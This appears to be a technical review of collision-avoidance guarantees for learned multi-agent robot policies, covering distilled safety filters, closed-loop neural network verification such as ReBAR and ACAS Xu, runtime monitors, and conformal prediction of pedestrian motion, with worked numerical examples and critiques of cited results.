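A central filter needs every agent's state and proposed action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that such a filter took 16.9 ms per step for 20 agents, a third of the time between decisions. The paper's aim is to use the filter to prevent collisions during training, then run the policy without it.

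Switching the filter off after training does not work. The team trained three double integrators among four obstacles with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, and treated the filter as part of the simulated environment. Without the filter, the agents all reached their goals but collided in 98.3% of runs.

One cause is action aliasing, a term from *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the robot 0.3 m from the wall proposes to drive straight at it, first at 0.4 m/s and later at 1 m/s. The filter reduces both speeds to 0.3 m/s, so both proposals produce the same movement and reward. Training therefore gives no information about which proposal is worse. The network may even assign a higher value to 1 m/s, because driving faster earns more reward in open space and the training data contain no collisions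 that would lower that value.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, had already shown that such corrections generally disrupt Q-learning, which learns a value for each action. Engineers can instead build the filter into the policy as its last layer and train through it. But then a small change in the unsafe part of a proposal has no effect on the final action, so training receives no signal to reduce that part. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this design than when the filter was part of the environment. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so the 1 m/s proposal would receive a larger penalty than the 0.4 m/s one.

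*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses penalties of this kind to train policies that run without a filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a humanoid robot this way to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. They also prove that a controller that meets the barrier condition in continuous time nearly meets it in small time steps. The proof covers the filtered actions during training, but not the network's own actions after the filter is removed.

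The filter also keeps the agents out of near-collisions during training, so the policy has no examples of how to get out of one, even if its proposed actions are penalized.

### Learning from executed actions and invented near-collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues address aliasing with implicit Q-learning, which values only actions that the agents carried out. Ordinary Q-learning estimates a situation's value from the best action available in it, which may be an unsafe proposal that the filter always changed. Implicit Q-learning fits this value to the recorded actions, weighting errors by 0.7 when an action did better than the estimate and by 0.3 when it did worse, so the estimate leans towards the better actions. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than estimated and up to six times more weight where the filter made a correction.

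To supply the missing near-collisions, the team uses distillation, which means training one system to reproduce the output of another. At each update, the program assembles 256 states:

- 40% are invented, with agents placed within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or one another and heading towards it;
- 30% come from recorded runs;
- 30% come from recorded runs with the agents' positions randomly shifted.

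In each state, a simple controller proposes an action that moves the agent towards its goal and around anything in the way. The filter corrects this action, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected action. The agents never carry out these actions, so the extra training cannot cause a collision.

The filter and the value networks use the state of the whole group, but only during training. The finished policy applies attention to whatever lies within the sensing radius, which is 2.5 m for single integrators and 3 m for double integrators. The double integrators have the same size, speed and braking as the small robots in the corridor calculation, which need a sensing range of only 1.17 m.

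### How far a small error can carry an agent

The trained policy does not match the filter exactly. For single integrators, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a small, persistent error cannot push an agent ever further past its safety margin. If the policy violates the barrier condition by at most ν, then dh/dt + αh ≥ −ν.

1. Over a time step Δt, h changes so that h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h(now) − νΔt. This holds for finite steps because distance is a convex function of position, so a straight step never reduces it by more than its initial rate of change implies.
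2. Suppose ν never exceeds a limit ν̄, and h is now at least −ν̄/α.
3. Then h(next) ≥ −(1 − αΔt)ν̄/α − ν̄Δt = −ν̄/α.
4. An agent that starts with h at zero or above therefore always has h ≥ −ν̄/α, as long as αΔt is less than 1.

In the study, α is 3 per second and Δt is 0.05 s. The barriers include a margin, so h reaches zero when an agent is still 7.5 cm from an obstacle. If ν never exceeds 0.15 m/s, h never falls below −0.15/3, or −5 cm, which leaves 2.5 cm before contact. Without the barrier's correction, an error of 0.15 m/s would use up the whole margin in half a second. But once h is negative, the condition requires the agent to move away, at a speed that cancels the error when h reaches −5 cm. An agent cannot hit an obstacle as long as ν stays below 3 × 0.075, or 0.225 m/s.

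For two agents the margin is 20 cm, so their combined error must stay below 0.6 m/s. An agent cannot reproduce the filter's output exactly, because that output depends on what its neighbour was about to do, but it can meet its own half of the constraint. The two agents never collide if each violates its half by less than 0.3 m/s. The cleaner from the example room violates her half by 1.5 m/s if she keeps walking at a robot after h has reached zero, so the theorem does not rule out a collision with her.

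If a distilled policy's action is within 0.1 m/s of the filter's output, it can break an obstacle constraint by at most 0.1 m/s. However, distillation reduces the average error over sampled states, while this guarantee requires a limit on the largest error the agents ever make.

To get from an average to a probability of collision, the team assumes coverage: no set of states may occur more than C times as often in use as in the states used for distillation. The probability that an agent has hit a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

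C × (average of ν²)/(αρ)²,

where ρ is the margin. For groups of five single integrators, the team measured a root-mean-square ν of 0.05 m/s on the distillation states. The highest C it measured for obstacles and walls in the training scenes was 0.83. The bound is then 0.83 × (0.05/0.225)², or about 4% per step. To cover a whole run, the bounds for all the steps have to be added, and the total passes 100% after about 25 steps, or just over a second. Since a run can last 1,000 steps, the formula gives no useful limit for a whole run, and the evidence that collisions are rare comes from simulation.

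### No collisions in 1,800 runs

The team tested the policies without a filter in a square 10 m wide, with agents starting on a circle and crossing to the opposite side. Each row of the table covers 300 runs, 100 for each of three trained policies. Both methods used local sensing.

| Motion | Agents | Obstacles | Distilled policy: runs with a collision | Distilled policy: agents that arrived | CBF-RL: runs with a collision | CBF-RL: agents that arrived |
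|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 1 | 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Single integrator | 3 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 5.7% | 37.7% |
| Single integrator | 3 | 4 | 0% | 95.4% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Double integrator | 1 | 4 | 0% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| Double integrator | 3 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| Double integrator | 3 | 4 | 0% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 11.4% |

By the rule of three, 1,800 runs without a collision put the upper limit on the episode collision rate at 0.17%. But 600 of these runs had only one agent, and the total mixes easy and hard settings. The setting with three double integrators among four obstacles had 300 runs, so its limit is 1%. Those 300 runs tested only three trained policies, so they are weaker evidence of how newly trained policies would perform.

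CBF-RL was originally a method for single robots. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted it to groups and chose the weight of its safety reward from three values, using one training run for each. In tests with three agents and four obstacles, few agents reached their goals, even with the filter still on. The team attributes this to CBF-RL's reward, which penalises approaching anything, while every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something. Better tuning might improve the result. The study also does not test the policies with a shared filter like Wang and colleagues', which would also avoid the central computation.

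In runs with three agents and four obstacles, when the team kept the attention network and changed only the sensing radius, agents with local or unlimited range had no collisions. The team still concludes that local sensing is safer than observing the whole scene, because policies with full observation, which used a different type of network, had collisions in 7% to 8% of the runs in this setting.

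### What each part of the training contributes

The team also removed parts of the method and tested the resulting policies with three double integrators among four obstacles. It then used the same policies, without further training, for 16 agents crossing a circle with two obstacles.

| Training | 3 agents: runs with a collision | 16 agents: runs with a collision | 16 agents: agents that arrived |
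|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning alone | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Implicit Q-learning removes most of the collisions in the small group, which supports the aliasing explanation. In the larger group, it fails completely without distillation, probably because the recorded runs contain no crowded near-collisions. Distillation alone is the safest option for 16 agents, but it only copies a simple controller corrected by the filter, and fewer agents arrive.

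The balance between distillation and reward also affects how many agents arrive and how often they collide. When the team reduced the weight of distillation to a fifth, 97.9% of the agents in groups of three arrived, up from 93.4%, still without a collision. With 16 agents, however, the share of runs with a collision rose from 7% to 36%. Tuning the policy only on groups of three would not reveal this increase.

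With the standard weights, policies trained with three double integrators had no collisions in groups of up to eight. With random starts and goals and two obstacles, fewer than 1% of runs with up to 16 agents had a collision, compared with 3.3% of runs with 20. In the circle layout, collisions occurred only in groups of more than 12, and most were with obstacles. Twenty of these small robots cover 1.4% of the floor, about half the share that ten robots cover in the example room, so the test does not show how the policies would behave in a dense crowd.

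### Why double integrators depend on measurement

The bound h ≥ −ν̄/α applies only to single integrators. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a similar bound for double integrators, which they also used for their drone flights, with an extra term for the time between decisions. This term is needed because the policy chooses an agent's acceleration only at the start of each step, while the direction to a round obstacle changes during the step as the agent moves past it.

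The extra term is too large for the theorem to guarantee safety at full speed. At 2 m/s, with the study's settings, the term is about 0.44 m for the smallest obstacles and 0.13 m for the largest, both of which exceed the 0.10 m margin. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a collision, even for a policy that meets the barrier condition at every decision.

The formula is pessimistic, but agents still used up 8 to 10 cm of the 10 cm margin when the team simulated an approach designed to exploit the effect. The team therefore relies on measured collision rates for double integrators. It recorded no collisions in 900 runs on the training scenes, which is compatible with a rate as high as one collision in 300 runs.

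## Computer verification of trained networks

A simulated run follows one path through the possible states, so most states remained untested even after Gadipudi and colleagues' double integrators completed 900 runs without a collision. Computer verification covers a whole set of states at once. A program takes the trained network and the equations of motion, and tries to prove that no state in the set leads to a collision. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a single state that breaks a rule but does not prove safety if it finds none. So far, verification has produced proofs mainly for small networks and a handful of agents.

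### Following a network around its loop

Most of these programs handle networks made of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A policy can consist of a single neuron. Suppose two robots face each other in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, with a gap g between their edges. At each step, each robot measures the gap as m and advances by max(0, m/4).

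If the measurements are exact, the robots together close half the gap, so the next gap is g/2. A positive gap therefore stays positive at every step, and the robots never collide. If each robot advanced by 0.6m instead, the next gap would be −0.2g, so any positive gap would lead to a collision at the next step.

If each measurement can be too large by up to e, each robot may advance by as much as (g + e)/4, and the next gap can be as small as (g − e)/2. A gap below e can then lead to a collision in one step, a gap below 3e in two and a gap below 7e in three. The robots are safe again if each advances by max(0, (m − e)/4), where m is its measurement.

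Closed-loop verification covers the repeated cycle in which the network's output changes the state and the new state becomes its next input. An open-loop check covers only a single output. For example, it might prove that a robot never chooses a speed above 0.5 m/s when the gap is under 1 m. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes an open-loop check that calculates guaranteed limits on a policy's outputs when its observations contain a bounded error. Open-loop checks are easier, but a policy can pass one and still steer into a collision over several steps.

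### Forward and backward sets

Reachability analysis extends the corridor calculation to larger networks. Forward analysis takes a set of starting states and computes all the states the agent could be in after one step, two steps and so on. The exact sets quickly become too complicated, so the program encloses each one in a simple, often convex, shape.

The enclosure can be too loose when an agent can pass an obstacle on either side. Suppose a robot in the example room drives towards a pillar, passing it on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. A convex shape that contains both groups of positions also contains the pillar, so the program cannot rule out a collision even though the robot always avoids it. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) reports this problem for a network that steers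 around a stationary agent. None of the simulated paths touched the stationary agent, but the forward sets overlapped it.

Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes the states from which the policy would lead to it. If the robot always avoids the pillar, there are no such states outside the pillar, regardless of how many routes go around it.

Backward sets usually take longer to compute than forward sets. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes forward sets for most of the steps and backward sets for the last few, then checks that the two do not meet. Proving that a simplified car with the largest controller stays out of unsafe states took 409 s this way, compared with 2,928 s for forward analysis alone. For an easier problem with a moving cart, the combination took about three times as long as forward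 analysis alone. The method handles nonlinear motion, but the tests had only one vehicle and at most six state variables, and the proofs cover 10 to 50 time steps.

The same team also computes backward sets from the goal to prove that a vehicle arrives. For this proof, the program underestimates the set of states from which arrival is certain, so that it doesn't include any state by mistake. To prove safety, it overestimates the set of states from which a collision is possible.

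### ReBAR step by step

Dong and colleagues' program, ReBAR, applies backward analysis to two agents that both move and both follow networks. A collision between moving agents can happen anywhere in a room, so in room coordinates the states that lead to one could cover the whole floor. ReBAR therefore uses relative coordinates:

1. It describes the pair by p, the position of the second agent relative to the first. Each agent has a radius of 0.5, and the program counts a collision whenever p lies in a square that extends 1 unit from the origin in each direction.
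2. It considers the set of all relative positions from which the two networks could bring p into the square at the next step.
3. It picks a direction a and finds b, the smallest value of a·p anywhere in this set. The whole set then lies on one side of the line a·p = b.
4. It repeats this for other directions. The lines form a polygon that contains the whole set.
5. It checks whether the polygon lies inside the square.

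If the polygon lies inside the square, the pair can never collide unless it starts in a collision. A pair outside the square is also outside the polygon, so it will still be outside the square one step later. The same argument applies to every later step, as long as the agents stay in the region that the program searched.

Step 3 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The motion is linear, and each neuron is linear in each of its two cases, where it outputs either zero or z. A variable for each neuron, equal to 0 or 1, records which case applies. Two networks with 40 neurons each can need 80 such variables, which have about 10²⁴ combinations. The solver rules out most combinations without trying each one, but larger networks can still take far too long.

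### What ReBAR verified

Dong and colleagues trained two networks to imitate reciprocal velocity obstacles, the predecessor of ORCA, on a million examples. ReBAR analysed the pair in 11 s but did not verify it as safe. The polygon extended beyond the square, particularly where the second agent was below and to the right of the first. The second agent's goal was above and to the left of the first agent's goal, so from there the agents had to change sides.

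The networks copied the planner closely, with a mean squared training error of 0.001, but the pair was still not verifiably safe. Measurement error may explain part of this result. The team allowed each measured coordinate to be off by 0.5, which equals an agent's radius, and in the corridor example such errors create dangerous states even with a sound policy.

Dong and colleagues report outright verification only for the network that steers around a stationary agent. They also analysed systems of up to ten agents, which took 200 to 320 s per pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so at the slowest rate the analysis takes about four hours on one computer, or just over five minutes if 45 computers share the work. This test measured only computing time, because the team had not trained these networks to avoid one another.

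If the proof fails, agents can still use the polygon while they move. It takes about 1.4 ms to check whether the pair might be inside it. If the pair cannot be inside, even allowing for measurement error, no collision can occur at the next step. A warning one step ahead may come too late for an agent that needs longer to brake, but the team also computed polygons for up to five steps.

Braking also complicates the proof for all time. If an agent needs several steps to stop, some states just outside the square are inevitable collision states, so the polygon extends beyond the square under any policy. A proof would have to consider velocity as well as position.

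ReBAR also checks positions only at the end of each step. Suppose the second agent is 1.05 units to the right of the first, and one step later it is 1.05 units above it. Both positions are outside the square, and the agents' speed limits allow the move. But if both agents move in straight lines, their centres are 0.74 units apart halfway through the step, so the discs overlap.

ReBAR requires linear motion and networks with ReLU or similar neurons, so it cannot handle the attention weights in many current policies. In the imitation test, each network learned to reach one fixed goal, so a new goal would require a new network and a new proof.

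### When a third agent changes the input

A proof that two robots never collide may not hold when other robots are present. Suppose robots A and B in the example room each observe only their nearest neighbour, and a program has proved that the two never collide. If a third robot, C, drives up to A and becomes its nearest neighbour, A's network receives C's position instead of B's. The proof covered only inputs that describe B, so A may swerve away from C and hit B.

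In a group of ten, every ReBAR network receives the states of all ten agents, and when the program checks one pair, it lets the other eight be anywhere in the region. A successful proof would therefore hold whatever those eight did. It would also be harder to obtain, because a single arrangement in which one agent hits the other while avoiding a third would defeat it. Adding an eleventh agent would change the input size and require redoing all the networks and proofs.

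Agents with a limited sensing radius R have a changing number of neighbours, and Dong and colleagues leave this case to future work. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) describes a theorem by Sälzer and Lange about graph networks whose nodes exchange messages. By this theorem, no algorithm can verify all such networks if a node may have any number of neighbours, but one exists if that number is limited. Only a limited number of agents fit within R, so verification is possible in principle, but in GCBF+ more than 80 can fit.

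Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, use statistics on how the other agents move instead of assuming the worst case. They trained groups of five to seven simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid, then fitted a decision tree to each drone's network and verified the trees. For each pair of drones, a program calculates the probability of a collision while the other drones move as they did in 1,000 recorded runs. The sum over all pairs is an upper limit on the group's collision probability if each pair's probability is correct.

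With seven drones, the sum was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% that the team found by simulation. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in modelling the other drones could add as much as 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. They conclude that the total would still be below their safety threshold of 1%, but adding 1.68 points to 0.41% gives 2.09%. They acknowledge that a guaranteed limit would require bounds on what the other drones can do.

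The trees also differ from the networks in 2.1% of decisions. Five drones making 200 decisions each would therefore act differently from their trees about 21 times in a run. The team also simulated the original networks, and the results differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is a loose check, because the collision probability in the main test was only 0.3%.

### Aircraft as the most developed case

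Engineers have worked on verifying collision avoidance networks for aircraft since about 2017. ACAS X warns pilots of an imminent collision and recommends a manoeuvre, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a score for each manoeuvre in many situations and stored the results in a table. To save memory, researchers trained 45 networks to approximate the table, each with six layers of 50 neurons, which took up a thousandth of the space.

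These networks became the standard test for verification programs. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and their co-authors published one of the first such programs, Reluplex, in 2017. It searches for an input that breaks a stated rule, and proves the rule if no such input exists. It considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to. One rule required the network to recommend a turn whenever another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

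Such rules are open-loop. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks the closed loop for an early version of the system. Its method rounds the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them, so the program needs to run the network only once for each combination of rounded values. The method starts from every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same altitude, then works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the next state. If a chain of states reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the rounded system is unsafe.

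Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, but still found cases where the original, unrounded networks allowed the aircraft to come too close. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved the rounded system safe, but only at one-second intervals. At the highest speeds in the study, two aircraft approach each other at 2,400 feet per second, fast enough to cross the whole danger zone between checks.

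Because this method only runs the network, it also works for networks with attention. The amount of computation depends on the number of values to round. With 100 levels for each of five values, there are 10¹⁰ combinations. A second intruder with its own position, heading and speed would add four more values and multiply that number by 100 million, although working backwards avoids having to check many of the combinations.

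In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) review how such systems gain approval. The version of ACAS X that regulators have accepted for airliners uses the table, not the networks. Its developers simulated encounters based on months of radar data, flew 279 scripted encounters and tried the system on ordinary flights for nine months. Formal methods and adaptive stress testing, an automated search for likely failures, supplemented these trials. Katz, Moss and colleagues conclude that certifying neural networks will require new regulatory processes.

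Pairwise analysis also suits aircraft better than robots in a crowd, because most aircraft encounters involve only one intruder. When there are several, ACAS X scores each manoeuvre against each intruder separately and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest score is highest, much as CADRL does.

### Checking only the states ahead

A program that runs while an agent moves can ignore most states, because the agent can reach only a few of them in the next few seconds. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) apply this idea to learned barrier functions in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. In their example, a grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has 10¹² points, while a single path through that space needs only about 100.

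At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. It needs the equations of motion and the limits on the controller's outputs, but not the controller itself. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor finds the nearby boundary where the barrier function is zero. A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces on which it is linear, so the monitor can check the barrier condition piece by piece. If the condition fails, a backup controller can take over.

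The team tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. A conventional program took 50 s to verify a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons, and 253 s for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the program had not produced a result after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, well within the 100 ms between control decisions.

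The monitor gave warnings more often when it checked further ahead. For a 16-layer network that the conventional program had found invalid, it gave warnings in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 s ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 s ahead. A warning means that the barrier condition fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that a collision would follow. A monitor for a robot among other agents would also need limits on those agents' movements, and the reachable region would grow with every neighbour.

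If inspectors have neither the network nor a model of the robot, they can only observe the robot's behavior. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scores recorded runs against timed rules, such as how smoothly a robot must turn, and designers use the scores to retrain the policy. The team calls this verification, but in this report's terms it is testing, and the team does not claim that it covers rare events. Their first example used 100 runs of a racing game. By the rule of three, 100 independent runs without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 3%.

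### From the model to the drones

A verification program proves a statement about a model of motion, a set of sensor errors and, in most cases, a copy of the network. Whether a machine is safe also depends on its brakes, processor and radio. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, measured several of these effects with eight drones outdoors. Every half second, each drone

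1. computes a box that should contain all its positions over the next 4 s, allowing for GPS errors;
2. broadcasts the box to the others;
3. compares its own box with each one it receives, and brakes if they overlap.

If every box is correct and arrives in time, drones whose boxes do not overlap cannot collide while the boxes are valid. Computing the boxes does not involve a neural network, so drones with learned policies could use them. But the boxes come from a simple model that extends each drone's current motion. A drone that receives a new command can leave its last box before it broadcasts the next one, and a learned policy may change its command at every step.

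The radios also lost about 40% of the messages, and the slowest message took 2.8 s to arrive, which left 1.2 s of the period it covered. Phillips and colleagues calculate a 99% chance that at least one of five messages gets through. This assumes that losses are independent, but a radio that cuts out for a few seconds would lose all five. A smaller problem was that the processor took up to 16 ms to compute a box in the first flights, despite a limit of 5 ms, because the program started another round of calculation whenever any time remained. The team fixed this by having the program predict how long the next round would take.

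To test the whole system, the team ordered the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions an average of 3.2 s ahead and avoided them by braking. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 2.1%. The true limit is higher because drones in the same flight shared the same radio network and weather.

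## Statistical guarantees about other agents' movements

If a robot allows for everything a person could do, the region the person might reach quickly grows to cover the whole floor of the example room. Conformal prediction uses past observations to find a smaller region that contains the person's next position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works with any prediction method and any pattern of movement, as long as the new situation resembles the recorded ones.

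### A radius from 99 past errors

Suppose a robot in the example room predicts where the cleaner will be in one second. It might use a neural network, or simply assume that she keeps her velocity. To turn the prediction into a region, engineers

1. record 99 separate occasions on which somebody walked through the room;
2. make the same kind of prediction on each occasion, and measure how far the person was from the predicted position one second later;
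3. sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.4 m.

Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 past errors in predicting a person's position is 0.4 m. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest. In that case it cannot exceed 0.4 m. A disc of that radius around the next prediction therefore contains the person with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with k past errors and an allowed failure probability δ, the radius is the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A poor predictor gets a larger radius, but the probability still holds.

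The 95% is an average over all occasions, and *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that such a guarantee does not hold for each scene separately. For example, if one person in ten turns, the disc might contain 99% of the people who walk straight on and only 59% of those who turn. The average would still be 95%, but the robot would have much less protection from the people who are hardest to avoid.

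The 95% is also an average over the sets of 99 errors that engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set gives too small a radius. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a stricter rule that allows for this. Under that rule, engineers have to take the 98th smallest of the 99 errors as their radius to be 95% sure that it covers at least 95% of future errors.

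### How a planner uses the radius

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) adds the prediction region's radius to the distance that a planner must keep. If the robot and the cleaner each have a radius of 0.3 m and the prediction region has a radius of 0.4 m, the robot's centre must stay at least 1 m from the cleaner's predicted position. As long as she ends up inside the region, their centres are at least 0.6 m apart, so they do not collide.

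The planner uses model predictive control, so it replans at every step, and it uses larger radii for steps further ahead. For the robot to be safe throughout a run, the one-step region has to contain the pedestrian at every step. If each region has a 95% chance of containing the pedestrian and the steps are independent, every region in a 20-step run will contain the pedestrian only 36% of the time.

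Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the allowed failure probability by the number of steps. For a total of 5% over 20 steps, each region may fail 0.25% of the time. At that rate, 99 past errors are too few, because the required rank is 100 and the radius is therefore infinite. The engineers need at least 399 recorded runs, and with exactly 399 the radius is the largest error among them.

Additional pedestrians weaken the guarantee in the same way. Dividing the 5% among ten people as well as 20 steps would require 3,999 runs. Lindemann and colleagues suggest recording only the largest error among all the pedestrians, so that one radius covers everyone. However, the guarantee then holds only for the number of people in the recordings. If the radius covers all three people in a recording 95% of the time and their errors are independent, it would cover all of a group of ten only 84% of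 the time.

The team first tested the regions on simulated pedestrians who moved by ORCA. In 498 of 500 new runs, three pedestrians stayed inside their regions for all 20 steps. This rate of 99.6% is well above the required 95% because dividing the failure probability by the number of steps is conservative. In a driving simulator, a car then crossed a junction with four pedestrians 100 times and came too close to a pedestrian in one run. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, just under the permitted 5%.

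But the car's planner differed from the one in the theorem. For each look-ahead time, it used the smallest of the radii calculated at different moments. It could also violate the distance constraint for a penalty, which ensured that it always had a solution. The theorem assumes that a solution exists. In a dense crowd, the regions can leave no room for the robot, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

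### When past errors stop being a guide

The ranking argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent errors from a single distribution are exchangeable.

Exchangeability fails if the crowd changes. For example, prediction errors recorded among office workers walking to meetings are a poor guide to the errors for children running through the same corridor.

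The guarantee also fails if the robot's own motion changes how people walk. Lindemann and colleagues assume that it does not, which they consider roughly true of a car that drives cautiously but possibly false when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian. The assumption is therefore weakest in close encounters, where the robot most needs the guarantee. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) adds that engineers often calibrate with simulations that contain only people, although people react differently to a robot than to one another.

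*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls the second problem endogenous distribution shift. When a robot is given a larger radius, it drives differently and the people around it respond, so the errors used to calculate the radius are out of date.

### Adjusting the radius during a run

A robot can check each prediction shortly afterwards, when it observes where the person went. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use these checks to correct the region as they go. Their method replaces the fixed failure probability α with a running value α_t, which it updates after every prediction:

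α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the region missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α_t adjusts. With a target α of 5% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, which makes the next region larger. A hit raises α_t by 0.00025. Nineteen hits therefore cancel one miss, which is the right ratio for 95% coverage.

This method does not need exchangeability. Once α_t drops below zero, the region becomes infinite and cannot miss, so α_t can never fall below −γ. For a similar reason, it can never rise above 1 + γ. Since the updates can only add up to a limited total, the share of misses in T predictions differs from α by at most

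(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If α₁ is also 5%, this comes to 191/T. A robot that makes ten predictions a second needs 32 minutes to bring the difference down to one percentage point. In a five-second encounter, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the radius vary more.

The long-run average also does not limit when the misses occur. A program could repeatedly mark the whole floor as dangerous for 19 steps and none of it at the 20th, and its coverage would be exactly 95% even if the robot hit someone at every 20th step.

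### Feeding the radii to a learned policy

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives adaptive radii to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A separate network predicts each pedestrian's next five positions. For each predicted position, three estimators that adjust at different speeds each keep a running radius, and the program favours the estimator that has recently done best. In the medium-speed estimator, the radius grows by 9 cm when the pedestrian's actual position falls outside it and shrinks by 1 cm when it falls inside. These changes balance when 90% of positions fall inside, which is the target.

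The policy receives the predictions and the radii as inputs. During training, the robot incurs a cost when it enters the area around a person's current position or either of the next two predicted regions. In constrained reinforcement learning, the training program maximises the reward while holding the average cost per run near a set limit. It gives the cost more weight when the average is above the limit and less when it is below, so engineers choose a limit instead of a fixed penalty.

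The team simulated a robot among 20 pedestrians in a square 12 m wide. The pedestrians used ORCA to avoid one another but ignored the robot. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 96.93% of runs and collided in 2.93%. SafeCrowdNav, the safer of two earlier learned policies, collided in 10.91%. A robot using ORCA collided in 27.5%, because ORCA assumes that each agent does half of the avoiding, and the pedestrians did nothing to avoid the robot.

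The radii account for only part of the improvement. The same network without radii or a cost limit collided in 7.33% of runs, and adding the radii only as inputs reduced this to 5.92%. The full method also made the robot slower, averaging 17.5 s per successful run compared with 12.9 s for the plain network. When the team relaxed the cost limit until the robot took 13.0 s, the collision rate rose to 6.24%, not far below the plain network's. Most of the added safety seems to come from longer and more cautious routes, although the team trained only one policy for each cost limit in this comparison.

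Yao and colleagues then changed the pedestrians' behaviour without retraining the policies. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, averaged over three trained versions of each policy.

| Pedestrians | Full method | Same network without radii or cost limit | SafeCrowdNav | CrowdNav++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.9 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| One in five walks at up to 2 m/s | 12.8 | 25.8 | 30.3 | 26.7 |
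| Social force model instead of ORCA | 1.0 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Walking in tight groups | 5.7 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 18.1 |

The full method succeeded in 87.2% of runs with the faster pedestrians, 99.0% with the social force model and 94.1% with groups. The social force model, which treats people as if forces pushed them apart, made the task easier for every learned policy. Its pedestrians turn less sharply and keep further apart than ORCA's, so unfamiliar behaviour is not always harder to handle. But faster pedestrians more than quadrupled the full method's collision rate.

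*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) retested the method with larger changes. The robot collided in 26.8% of runs when streams of fast pedestrians crossed its route, in 19.9% when two streams merged, and in 30.1% when three quarters of the pedestrians sped up during the run. Li and colleagues replaced the circular regions with ellipses that stretch in the directions where the predictor errs most, and based the cost limit on the worst 5% of training runs. These changes lowered the three rates to 21.4%, 13.3% and 24.3%.

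The guarantee applies only to the prediction regions, and only to their average coverage over time. Yao and colleagues measured coverage of 90% to 92%, with a target of 90%. Li and colleagues found that, in the crossing streams, the circular one-step regions covered 88% of pedestrians after 2.5 s, 52% after 10 s and 91% after 20 s. The program also capped every radius at 1 m, so the guarantee no longer holds when a larger radius is needed.

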